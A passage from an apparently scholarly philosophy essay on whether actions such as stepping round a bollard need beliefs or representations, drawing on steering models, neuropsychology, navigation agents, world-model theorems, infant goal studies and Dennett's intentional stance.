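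It also doesn't refute non-mental intentionality, but it makes the idea less interesting. If sugar is directed at dissolving, non-mental intentionality is everywhere, and saying that a walker's step is directed at a bollard tells us little about walkers. A useful account has to identify something that the step has and the sugar lacks. The best candidate is the possibility of error, since sugar that stays dry or falls into the wrong cup of tea hasn't failed or made a mistake.

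### Representations detached from the present situation

Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999) hold in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents* that only agents with representations can make mistakes or be directed at what is absent. They begin with animals that move towards light, which they call a mere reflex because the light leads to the movement without any representation in between.

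When a chicken sees a certain shape in the sky and takes it for a hawk, its brain adds something to what its eyes supply, so the chicken can be wrong. Brinck and Gärdenfors call this representation "cued", because something present prompts it. "Detached" representations can occur whether or not what they represent is present. For example, a rat that finds the best path through a maze seems to have an inner map that includes food it can't yet see. A chimpanzee may leave a termite hill to look for a twig to strip and use for catching termites. It seems to have a representation of a stick that doesn't yet exist.

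Brinck and Gärdenfors call an animal's detached representations its "inner world". An animal with an inner world can try out actions in its head before risking them in reality. But to act on these representations, it must connect them with its present situation. A woman who knows that Liz Taylor has a dental appointment at noon on the first of April will miss it unless she also knows that she is Liz Taylor and that today is the first of April. Brinck and Gärdenfors therefore require an intentional agent to have both detached representations and representations tied to its own position. They add that, for the highest level of intentionality, the agent must be able to represent itself independently of its present situation.

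This proposal explains the search for the spare key well. Nothing in the drawer prompts it, so something in the searcher has to keep the search going and determine what would count as finding the key. But a cued representation is enough for the shadow, because the shadow is there in front of the walker, like the shape above the chicken.

The proposal is less convincing as a requirement on all directedness. Brinck and Gärdenfors start by calling an agent intentional if we can explain its behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states, so it isn't surprising that they find representations necessary. Their account of error is also doubtful. They say that an animal makes a mistake when acting on its categorisation turns out to be bad for it. But if a walker swerves round a shadow and happens to miss a patch of ice, the swerve was good for the walker even though the walker was wrong about the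 shadow.

The pedestrian, the sonar robot and the river do differently on the three tests.

| Case | Can the object be absent? | Can there be a mistake? | Does the description matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stepping round a bollard | Not if the step is about this particular bollard. A swerve with no obstacle there can still be a response to obstacles as a kind. | Yes, as when the pedestrian swerves round a shadow. | Not for "avoids the bollard". It does for "steps aside in order to avoid the bollard". |
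| Sonar robot turning from a wall | Not if the turn is about this particular wall. A stray echo can make the robot turn when no wall is there. | Yes, but only given what its builders made it to do. | Yes, because its function is to avoid walls and not green things. It can't treat one wall in two ways, as Sapna treats Orwell. |
| River bending round a rock | No. The river's tendency to run downhill can go unfulfilled, but so can the solubility of sugar. | No. | Only as it does in any explanation that cites a cause. |

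## Whether avoiding and reaching need internal representations

Agre and his critics disagreed about how much an agent has to store to act well. Psychologists have tested this for avoiding obstacles and reaching for things. One approach is to find a rule that matches how people steer, and then check what information it uses.

Fajen, Warren and colleagues did this for walking in *A Dynamical Model of Visually-Guided Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection* (2003). People walked around a 12-metre-square room wearing headsets that showed a virtual scene. In one experiment, a goal appeared to one side after they had walked a metre. In another, an obstacle appeared near their path while they were walking towards a goal. People turned towards a goal faster when it was nearer to them or at a wider angle from their direction of travel. They turned away from an obstacle faster when it was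 nearer to them or closer to their line of travel.

### The steering equation

Fajen and colleagues summed up these results in an equation for how the walker's rate of turning changes:

turning acceleration = −b × turning rate − k_g × goal angle × (e^(−c₁ × goal distance) + c₂) + k_o × obstacle angle × e^(−c₃ × |obstacle angle|) × e^(−c₄ × obstacle distance)

The angles, in radians, run from the direction of the goal or obstacle to the walker's heading, and the distances are in metres. The first term is damping, which resists turning and stops the walker from swinging from side to side. The second pulls the heading towards the goal like a spring, and pulls harder the further the walker is pointing away. This pull weakens with distance, but c₂ keeps it from disappearing, so the walker can still steer towards a distant goal.

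The last term pushes the heading away from the obstacle. The push is zero if the obstacle is directly ahead, strongest when it is about 9 degrees to one side, and weaker beyond that. It also weakens with distance. Obstacles more than 30 degrees to the side or 4 metres away have almost no effect.

The model best fitted the walkers with b = 3.25, k_g = 7.5, c₁ = 0.4, c₂ = 0.4, k_o = 198, c₃ = 6.5 and c₄ = 0.8. With these values, its turns closely matched people's average turns (r² was about 0.98 in both experiments).

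Suppose a walker is heading straight for a goal 8 metres away, at 1 metre per second, and there is a post 3 metres away, 4 degrees to the right. The goal term is zero because the walker is already facing the goal, and the damping term is zero because the walker isn't turning. In radians, 4 degrees is 0.07, so the obstacle term is 198 × 0.07 × e^(−0.45) × e^(−2.4), or about 0.8. Positive numbers are accelerations to the left, so the walker starts to turn left. Solving the equation in small steps gives the rest of the path.

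| | At the start | After 1 second | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Straight at the goal | 13° left of the original course | 15° left of the original course |
| Post | 3 m away, 4° to the right of the heading | 2 m away, 21° to the right | 1.2 m away, 44° to the right |
| Obstacle term | +0.80 | +1.30 | +0.41 |
| Goal term | 0 | −0.82 | −1.17 |
| Damping term | 0 | −0.86 | +0.50 |
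| Total | +0.80 | −0.38 | −0.26 |

After one second the walker is still turning left, but more and more slowly. The heading reaches about 17 degrees left and then swings back. By two seconds the walker is turning right, so the damping term has changed sign. The walker passes the post with about 70 centimetres to spare and carries on to the goal.

### A route that nobody planned

This route comes from applying the same rule repeatedly as the angles and distances change, and nothing in the equation represents it. With several obstacles, the model adds a term for each, and the results can look like decisions. Fajen and colleagues placed one obstacle slightly to the right of the walker's course and another, slightly further away, to the left. When the further one was half a degree to the left, the simulated walker went to the left of both. At 5 degrees it went to the right of both, and at 15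 degrees it went between them. In simulations with ten randomly scattered obstacles, the walker always reached the goal without hitting any.

When an obstacle stood between the walker's heading and the goal, the model was slightly more biased toward the longer route than people were. Raising c₄ from 0.8 to 1.6 corrected this by making obstacles matter only at closer range. The change was small, but the values from the first two experiments did not carry over exactly to the third.

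The model also treats obstacles as points, so it can't yet handle a wide one, and it may steer an agent into an obstacle at the centre of a perfectly symmetrical group. It works only when the goal is in view. Fajen and colleagues expected that finding a way through a maze would take more knowledge of the surroundings.

So a walker could avoid a bollard without a map, a plan or a memory of the street. But the equation requires the bollard's angle and distance at each moment, and something in the walker, which Vera and Simon would call a symbol, has to supply them. A good fit also doesn't show how people produce these paths, because someone who built an inner map of the room and kept consulting it might walk the same way. A better test is to see how people walk when they can no longer see the room.

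### When people lose sight of the target

Zhao (2015), in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, had people walk to intercept a target that changed speed. If they could see the target after the change, they adjusted their heading to suit its new speed. If it was hidden, they turned by a constant angle. An accurate inner model of the target's motion should have let them keep adjusting while it was out of sight, but Zhao found no evidence of such a model. But the walkers did learn to adjust their heading before the change came, so they had retained something from earlier trials.

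Other experiments on walking and hand movements fit this pattern. When people can see what they are dealing with, current vision is normally enough, and relying on a stored model instead makes them less accurate. When the view is blocked, they can still act, though usually less well, by using spatial memory, rules of thumb and learned links between what they see and how they move. A pedestrian avoiding a bollard in plain view doesn't need a memory of where it is, but someone crossing a dark bedroom remembers roughly where the bed is, and that memory is a representation by any ordinary standard.

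### Posting a card without seeing the slot's angle

The patient D.F., whom Kelly discusses, is the best-known evidence that current vision needn't work by giving people beliefs about what is in front of them. Carbon monoxide poisoning at the age of 34 had damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain, and she could no longer recognise objects by their shape. In 1991, Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues showed her a slot that they could set at different angles. When they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, without reaching towards the slot, the angles she chose were close to random. When they asked her to post the card, she turned it to about the right angle as her hand moved forward, and did nearly as well as people with normal vision.

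She showed the same split with blocks of different widths. She couldn't indicate a block's width with her finger and thumb, but when she picked it up, her grip opened to suit it. When she had to mime the grasp just two seconds after the block had gone, her grip no longer reflected its width.

Thomas Schenk questioned this evidence in 2012, using a mirror so that D.F. saw a block in one place while her hand went to another. When there was nothing there for her to feel, her grip stopped matching the width she saw. Schenk concluded that she had been relying partly on touch from one trial to the next. Robert Whitwell and colleagues replied with an experiment where the object she felt always had the same width, so she could not learn the width of the block she saw by touch. Her grip still matched the width she saw. Touching something seems to matter, perhaps because it makes the movement a real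 grasp, but touch can't explain how her grip matched the width of each block.

D.F. was apparently not aware of the slot's angle, and she probably didn't believe it had that angle either, since she couldn't use the information to answer a question or match a card. But she clearly had other relevant beliefs, such as that there was a slot and that the doctors wanted her to post something. The case also doesn't support the idea that reaching needs no representation. Something in her brain varied with the slot's angle and turned her hand to match. If it had been off by 30 degrees, it would have turned her hand wrongly. This is much like the motor representations Butterfill and Sinigaglia describe.

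In a 2004 experiment closer to the bollard case, Robert McIntosh and colleagues studied a man who, after a stroke, often failed to notice things on his left when there was also something on his right. He reached forward past objects that might get in his way. An object on the left shifted the path of his hand just as much when he said it wasn't there as when he reported it. So someone can avoid an obstacle they sincerely deny seeing. Unlike the phone users whom Hyman and colleagues stopped on a path, he was reporting on the same reach, so forgetting is a much less likely explanation.

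### Grasping under an illusion

A disc looks larger when small circles surround it than when large ones do. In 1995, Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues put thin discs about 3 centimetres across inside such circles. For two discs to look the same size, the one among the large circles had to be about 2.5 millimetres wider. But when people picked up a disc, the opening between finger and thumb depended mainly on its real size. Many researchers took this to mean that healthy people have one visual system for perceiving things and another for acting on them, as D.F. does.

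Volker Franz and colleagues objected in 2000 that the two tasks weren't comparable. People judged two discs at once, each in its own misleading setting, but grasped only one. Comparing two discs directly makes the illusion larger than the sum of its effects on each disc alone. When Franz and colleagues had people judge one disc at a time, the illusion affected judgement and grip by similar amounts.

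Defenders of the two systems suggested that the grip had changed because the fingers were avoiding the surrounding circles as obstacles, rather than because of the illusion. In 2016, Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested this in four laboratories with 144 people. They found that the illusion did affect grasping and that avoiding obstacles couldn't explain the effect.

The illusion is therefore poor evidence that a separate, more accurate view of the world guides the hand. It still shows that awareness can differ from belief, because people who have measured the discs know that they are equal, yet one still looks larger. The later results slightly support defenders of representation. If people open their hands too wide for a disc because of the circles around it, it is natural to say that something in them misrepresents its size. An opponent could answer that the grip is responding to the whole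 display, but would then have to explain why it responds as it would to a larger disc.

### Correcting a reach against one's own intention

In 2000, Laure Pisella and colleagues asked people to point quickly at a target that sometimes jumped to one side just as the hand set off. They told some participants to stop at once if it jumped. These participants often failed to stop, and their hands veered towards the new position in movements lasting only a little over 200 milliseconds. These unwanted corrections did not occur when the signal was a change of colour instead. A patient with damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, could make only slow and deliberate corrections.

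The correction is intentional in the sense that it is directed at the target's new position, but not in the sense of being done on purpose, because the person is trying not to make it. Its direction can't come from the intention to stop. A follower of Searle could say it comes from the original intention to point at the target, which the movement system kept carrying out. That is possible, but the original intention concerned a target in a different place, and the person had agreed to abandon that intention if the target moved.

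These participants could usually tell that the target had jumped. In an earlier experiment by Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc, the target moved while people's eyes were darting towards it, when vision is poor. They never noticed the move but still reached the new position. They presumably believed, if they believed anything about it, that the target had stayed where it was. So people can guide a reach with information that they are unaware of and that conflicts with what they believe. In both experiments, though, the correction depends on a signal about where the target is now.

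### Maps in agents that cannot see

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) built their own subjects, so they could rule out every source of information except the one under test, which is hard to do with people. They trained neural networks to move through simulated houses to a point such as "5 metres north, 2 metres west". The agents had no vision, hearing or touch, and sensed only changes in their own position and direction. Nothing in their design was meant for making maps.

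The agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time in houses they had never been in. They navigated largely by following walls, and detected collisions when a step forward failed to move them as usual. Agents without memory almost always failed. Performance kept improving as Wijmans and colleagues extended the memory to cover more of the journey, up to about a thousand steps.

Wijmans and colleagues tested what was in the memory by letting one agent finish a journey and copying its memory into a second agent at the starting point. The first agents scored 62.9 per cent for path efficiency, where 100 means taking the shortest route every time. The second agents scored 85.0, because they took short cuts and left out the first agents' detours. They did equally well going from the goal back to the start. Memories from untrained agents that had followed the same paths were no better than blank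 ones.

This resembles Vera and Simon's example of the chimpanzee that goes straight back to hidden food. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory. The plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for untrained agents.

The transplant is better evidence of an internal map than the floor plans are. The network that drew the plans had learned what houses are usually like, so some of the knowledge in them came from that network rather than from the agent's memory. The transplanted memory changed what a second agent did, although that agent had learned to use such memories. But Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in sighted agents, and they suspect that these agents can manage with simpler methods. As Agre might have expected, a network may not build an internal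 model if it doesn't need one.

Later work examined in more detail how such states affect behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained on a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers found inner states corresponding to the squares the agent was going to use, and altered them to steer it along a longer path. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained differently can track their position in different ways. One model still followed loops of 4 to 12 moves perfectly after the researchers erased its record of the moves from its eighth layer onwards, so by that layer it had a state that was sufficient without the record. Other models seemed to keep recomputing their position from the record.

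*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes reconstructing a rough map of a grid from a model's internal activity. A flexible decoder got up to 75.7 per cent of the squares right, but a simple one got only 39.1 per cent, which makes it harder to tell how much of the map was in the model and how much the decoder supplied. The maps were also less accurate after the model had reasoned about its next move. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents that plan and remember but don't yet use structured maps. Maps are evidently one way to navigate, but networks don't always develop them.

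### The theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that some agents must contain a model of their environment. The proof concerns an agent's policy, the rule that gives its next action for any goal and any history of events. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the effects of its actions have fixed probabilities, and that it can see exactly which state it is in.

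The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It must achieve every goal in a large set with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success, where δ is its failure rate. The goals can have up to n stages. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the policy can then work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

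If P is 0.5 and the agent always has the best possible chance of success, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 stages and 0.05 for goals of 201. Richens and colleagues call a list of such probabilities a world model because it predicts what will follow from any series of actions.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot is going to push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We let the robot choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times, and its first move shows which it has chosen. A competent robot will choose "more than 2" if r is 2, and "at most 9" if r is 9. As we raise r, it switches at 7, because the door is more likely than not to open at least 7 times, but not more than 7. So we can tell from the switching point that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, even if we have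 never seen it. The estimate becomes more precise with more pushes, but is less precise if the robot is imperfect.

Richens and colleagues also tested this on trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

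Agents with only immediate goals are exempt, because an agent that cares only about what its next action brings about needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an ideal agent of this kind reveals nothing definite about how likely its actions are to work.

The theorem doesn't apply to the sonar robot, both for this reason and because the robot has one built-in task rather than a wide range of goals. The same is true of the steering equation by itself. A pedestrian can pursue many long-term goals, so the theorem suggests that the whole person has a world model, if the idealised conditions are close enough to real life. But it doesn't follow that this model is involved in stepping round a bollard.

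### What the later results add

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. Strangely, the extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the real states and the agent can pursue them by choosing the better bet and then wandering at random. Cifuentes points out that an agent can then achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

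Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question the assumption that agents are generally competent. They prove that, for any fixed failure rate, an agent that has no memory, never acts at random and is less than optimal will exceed that rate on some long enough goal. The world model we can recover from a realistic agent is therefore accurate only for the parts of the world the agent handles well. The agent may be quite wrong about the rest and still succeed at what it does.

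Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent with a single goal. If we know nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is best there gives us exactly n log m bits of information. A very simplified sonar robot might have two states, "clear" and "wall ahead", and two actions, "go on" and "turn". Its policy carries two bits, just enough to pick out one of the four rules it could follow, so if the policy counts as a world model, it is a very small one.

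Some of the disagreement comes from the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for many kinds of system, and that even a policy can count as containing a model of the world. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes predicting what will happen given how the agent usually behaves from predicting what would happen if it did something else. Planning needs the second kind of prediction, which a compact model of the first kind doesn't necessarily provide.

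### Whether a recoverable world model is a belief

A locksmith can work out the shape of a lock from its key. The key carries this information because it opens the lock, but it has no beliefs about the lock. Much the same is true of the robot with two bits.

A general agent is a harder case, because its information has to serve many different goals, which is one of the marks of belief. People who believe that a bridge is closed will act on that belief whether they are going to work, meeting a friend or giving directions. Someone who thinks that a belief is nothing more than a disposition to act in such ways could say that the agents in the theorem have beliefs.

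But the theorem leaves out too much to support that conclusion. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan or knows anything about its environment. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Beliefs can also be false, whereas the theorem recovers true probabilities by assuming that the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues do describe a variant that recovers the agent's own, possibly mistaken, model, but it assumes that the agent has one. The design in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to ordinary belief because the policy itself can use a stored estimate of how things currently are, whereas in the theorem only an outsider extracts the model, by querying the policy.

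So a recoverable world model isn't enough for belief. Good evidence could come from an experiment that gives an agent a false map. Researchers could find the part of a navigating agent's memory that represents a doorway and alter it to represent a wall. If the agent has something like a belief, it should take the long way round whatever its goal and whichever way it is travelling, and it should stop taking the detour once it has accidentally gone through the doorway. If only one practised route changes, the state is more like a habit. The experiment on the box-pushing agent did something similar with plans, and *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes tests that replace or scramble the inner states most closely tied to navigation.

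Richens and colleagues warn that such tests may be circular, since expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to the change comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. The tests would be circular if researchers assumed that the agent would adapt sensibly, but they can find that it doesn't.

Experiments can settle whether a distracted walker has a belief about the bollard. Researchers could stop walkers just as they begin to steer round a post, block their view, and ask them to lean an umbrella against the nearest upright thing. If the walkers can do it, the information guiding their feet was also available for other purposes, as a belief would be. If they can't, although they were about to walk round the post without touching it, the information was probably guiding only their feet. No experiment of this kind will show that avoiding things requires no representation at all, because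 that depends partly on what we count as a representation, as it did with Pengi's markers.

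## Whether we attribute purposes without attributing beliefs and desires

Someone who sees a walker step round a bollard knows at once what the step was for, usually without asking what the walker believed. If people can recognise a purpose without thinking about mental states, perhaps such states aren't part of the idea of a purpose. Much of the evidence comes from infants, who expect things to pursue goals well before they can talk about beliefs or desires.

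### The circle that jumped

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested this with a cartoon in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a block between them. Twelve-month-olds watched it repeatedly until they began to lose interest. The researchers then removed the block and showed the infants two new scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

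The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was the familiar movement, and the straight path didn't revive their interest. If they had merely got used to the jump, they should have found the straight path more interesting. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so these infants apparently expected the circle to take the direct route once nothing was in its way.

In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely describes a control group that first saw the same jump with the block behind the small circle, where it wasn't an obstacle. These infants looked equally long at the two test scenes. So seeing a circle jump and arrive was not enough to create the expectation, and the jump also had to be a sensible way to get there.

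Later experiments found differences of several seconds in looking time. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (Chuey, Asaba and colleagues, 2021) reports a version in which an agent jumped over a tall barrier, which the researchers then replaced with a low one. The 20 six-month-olds looked for an average of 16.3 seconds when the agent still jumped high and 11.4 seconds when it jumped just high enough. In an online replication with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months, the averages were 19.7 and 14.1 seconds. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025), 24 twelve-month-olds looked for 17.3 seconds at a needless detour and 10.0 seconds at a direct approach.

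Csibra and Gergely argue in *Teleological understanding of actions* that even if infants simply expect things to take the shortest path, this expectation already involves a destination, because a path can only be the shortest one to a particular place. Infants also don't always expect the shortest path. They accept a longer detour if the shorter route would mean squeezing through a narrow gap.

Infants can even infer a goal that they never see achieved. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes a cartoon in which a large ball follows a small one. The small ball slips through a gap that is too narrow for the large ball, which goes round and continues in the same direction. When the researchers widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. They seemed to understand that the large ball was chasing the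 small one, although it never caught it.

### The teleological stance

Gergely and colleagues at first described the infants as taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by the beliefs and desires of a rational agent. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, proposed a simpler "teleological stance", which relates an action, the state it leads to, and the physical circumstances. That state counts as the action's goal if the action is the most sensible way to reach it in those circumstances. The infant needs to represent the circles and the block, but needn't suppose that the small circle represents anything.

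Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by an earlier mental state. But the second answer convinces us only because being on the other side would make sense of crossing. So they think that when we explain an action by a desire, we use the same simpler reasoning about outcomes and also attribute a mental state.

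Csibra and Gergely suggest that children make this addition because the simpler reasoning fails when someone pretends or acts on a false belief. Searching an empty box for a toy makes no sense given where the toy really is. The child can still explain the search by imagining a world in which the toy is in the box and attributing that world to the searcher as a belief. Csibra and Gergely compare this with mathematicians' introduction of imaginary numbers, which allowed them to take the square root of any real number. If they are right, every child goes through something like the history of Michael Thompson's imaginary society, whose members talked about actions before they talked about wants.

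However, an infant might instead think that the small circle wants to reach the large one and believes that the block is solid. Csibra and Gergely admitted that their results didn't rule this out, because both interpretations predict the same behaviour when an agent's beliefs are true. They suggested testing autistic children, who often have difficulty with tasks about beliefs. If these children passed the test with the circles, it would suggest that recognising goals doesn't depend on attributing mental states. Csibra and Gergely expected them to pass, but nobody had yet done the experiment.

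In *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, Premack and Premack (1997) thought that even the idea of efficiency was too sophisticated for infants. They argued that infants attribute only a goal, and expect anything with a goal to adjust when its target moves or a barrier disappears. They also rejected Dennett's view that an object tracking a target turns left because it believes that turning left will bring it into contact with the target. They thought that most such adjustments follow automatically from perceiving a change.

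This is a useful objection to the original claim about beliefs, but it doesn't explain the control group's results. The small circle had the same target and made the same jump whether the block was in front of or behind it. Efficiency explains why only one group of infants formed an expectation. Premack and Premack say no theory yet predicts which paths infants will treat as aimed at a goal.

### Encountering and registering

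Other experiments suggest that infants do take account of what an agent has and hasn't seen. Chuey and colleagues describe one in which a toy bear repeatedly took its favourite toy from a box while two rabbits watched. The toy then moved to another box, and both boxes closed. When the bear came back, one rabbit opened the old box for it and the other opened the new one. If the rabbits had seen the move, 17 of 22 fifteen-month-olds reached for the rabbit that opened the new box. If they hadn't, 19 of 24 reached for the rabbit that opened the old box. That rabbit was apparently trying to give the bear its toy, although the box no longer contained it.

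The teleological stance can't explain this by itself, because opening an empty box doesn't help anyone get a toy. Yet Butterfill and Apperly note in *Joint Action & the Emergence of Mindreading* that three-year-olds systematically fail when researchers ask them to predict what someone with a false belief will do. It would be odd if one-year-olds had a full understanding of belief and three-year-olds couldn't use it.

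Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, offer a solution to this puzzle. Someone could keep track of other people's beliefs, within limits, by using relations between agents and objects, without thinking of the beliefs as beliefs. An agent "encounters" an object when it is within the agent's field, which depends on such things as how near the object is and which way the agent is facing. An agent "registers" an object at a place if that is where the agent most recently encountered it.

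A few principles connect these relations with action. Agents can't act purposefully on an object they haven't encountered. They succeed only if they register the object where it actually is, and they act as if it is where they register it. So an infant could work out that a rabbit last encountered the toy in the old box and will look for it there, without needing the idea of a thought that could be true or false.

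Unlike believing, registering relates an agent to an object and a place regardless of how the agent thinks of the object. An observer who tracked only registrations therefore couldn't understand why Sapna seeks out Orwell but avoids Blair, who is the same person.

Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this limit in 2013 with a figure that was a different colour on each side, so that someone who saw it from only one angle could mistake it for two figures. Young children and adults looked at the right place before an agent acted when the agent was wrong about where an object was, but not when the agent was wrong about which object it was, though adults could still give the right answer in words. This supports the minimal theory, but the evidence is mixed. Rose Scott and colleagues reported in 2015 that 17-month-olds understood an attempt to fool someone with a look-alike toy, which registration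 alone can't explain. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues failed to reproduce several earlier findings about where people look when an agent has a false belief.

Zawidzki (2011), in *How to Interpret Infant Socio-Cognitive Competence*, prefers to extend the teleological stance. On this account, infants see a short stretch of behaviour as a sensible means to a goal, given the information available to the agent, without attributing anything like a belief.

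Registering is especially interesting for anyone who thinks that directedness can belong to a relation between agent and object. An agent can register an object incorrectly, even though the object has to exist and it doesn't matter how anyone describes it. The mistake depends on where the agent encountered the object, where the object is now, and what the agent's goal is. But a past encounter can influence what the agent does now only if something in the agent has preserved its effect. A theory of how rabbits act has to include this inner state, even though an infant can predict what a rabbit will do without considering it.

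### What adults mean by "intentionally"

Adults require more than a goal before they call an action intentional. In 1997, the psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people largely agreed about which of 20 described behaviours were intentional, whether or not they had been given a definition. They then asked other people what "intentional" meant, and their answers included a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action would lead to it, an intention to act, and awareness of acting.

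Nobody listed skill, but further tests showed that people also require it. If a novice at darts tries for a difficult target and hits it by luck, most people say he tried to hit it but not that he hit it intentionally. This resembles the case of Brown, who hoped to roll a six and did.

By this standard, as on Davidson's and Anscombe's accounts, walkers unaware of the bollard don't avoid it intentionally. So an infant's notion of a goal doesn't amount to the adult notion of doing something on purpose.

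Knobe soon found a complication. In 2003 he gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment is harmed. Of those who read this story, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The second story replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23 per cent of its readers said that he helped the environment intentionally.

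This asymmetry, now called the side-effect effect, is one of the most reliable results in experimental philosophy. In 2018, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people in many countries. On a seven-point scale, participants' agreement that the chairman acted intentionally averaged 5.3 for harming and 2.2 for helping. Researchers have found the same asymmetry in preschool children.

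Knobe concluded that moral judgement is part of how people decide what is intentional. Others think that people say "intentionally" to express blame because it is the closest word available, as Zaibert suggested about Brown and the revolver. The philosopher Richard Holton proposed in 2010 that the asymmetry concerns norms. On his account, a person who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but a person conforms to a norm intentionally only if they are guided by it. Holton's proposal is attractive because it explains the asymmetry without treating most people as confused.

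None of these explanations supports the claim that an action can be intentional without a mind. The chairman didn't aim at the harm, so the results count against the view that people must desire whatever they do intentionally. But he still had beliefs and desires, since he knew about the harm and chose the programme for profit. A chairman who had never heard of the harm would be a better parallel to the distracted walker, and Malle and Knobe's account implies that he didn't cause it intentionally.

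### Recognising a purpose and having one

The small circle in the cartoon has no goal. An animator drew it and could have made it move through the block. Infants who expect it to take the sensible route are treating it as if it had a goal, and so are adults who say that it wants to reach the other circle. So the fact that people readily see a purpose in something is poor evidence that it has one.

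People can also recognise purposes without knowing what they consist in. Children can recognise water before they have heard of hydrogen, even though water contains hydrogen. Infants may likewise recognise goals without thinking of beliefs, even if nothing can have a goal unless it has beliefs. The infant studies show at most that the concept of a goal can come before the concept of belief.

What adults say is more relevant to what "on purpose" means than to whether an action is about something. The meaning of "on purpose" depends partly on how people use it, so if nearly everyone refuses to call an action intentional when the agent was unaware of it, a philosopher who calls it intentional may be using the word in a different sense. But most people have no settled use for the philosophical term "intentionality", and surveys can't show whether a frog's snap is directed at a fly.

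### Beliefs that consist in patterns of behaviour

Dennett thinks that recognising beliefs and having them are more closely connected than this. We can predict what something will do from its physical make-up, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent. In the last case, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. Few people could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often do so by assuming that it wants to win. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way really has beliefs and desires.

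Dennett does not count a thing as having beliefs and desires if attributing them adds nothing to our predictions. We could describe a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, but we could already predict that it would stay put. The same reasoning excludes a river, whose course we can predict from gravity and the shape of the ground.

In principle, a perfect physicist could predict the walker's movements too. Dennett replies that the physicist would miss a real pattern: if the street had been closed, the walker would still have reached the station, by different movements. This pattern exists whether or not anybody notices it, so on Dennett's view people's beliefs don't depend on somebody's decision to interpret them.

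Philosophers who treat belief as a disposition reach a similar position. They hold that believing a bridge is closed is being ready to act accordingly. Eric Schwitzgebel adds readiness to have certain experiences, such as surprise on seeing a car drive across. He also allows for in-between cases, where someone has only some of the relevant dispositions. The distracted walker may be one, because the walker is disposed to steer round the bollard but not to mention it or to be surprised if it disappears.

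Dennett suggests that having a belief requires very little, and he is willing to credit even a thermostat with very simple beliefs. If he is right, the rat that presses a lever for sugar has a belief about the lever, and the claim that an action can be on purpose without a belief and a desire would fail for lack of examples.

But this would vindicate Davidson in name only, because he needed beliefs and desires to cause actions. If believing that something is in the way partly consists in being ready to step round it, then stepping round it is an instance of the pattern that partly makes up the belief, as well as something the belief explains. Someone who thinks that directedness belongs to organised behaviour can accept nearly all of this and disagree only about whether to call the pattern mental.

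### The circularity objection

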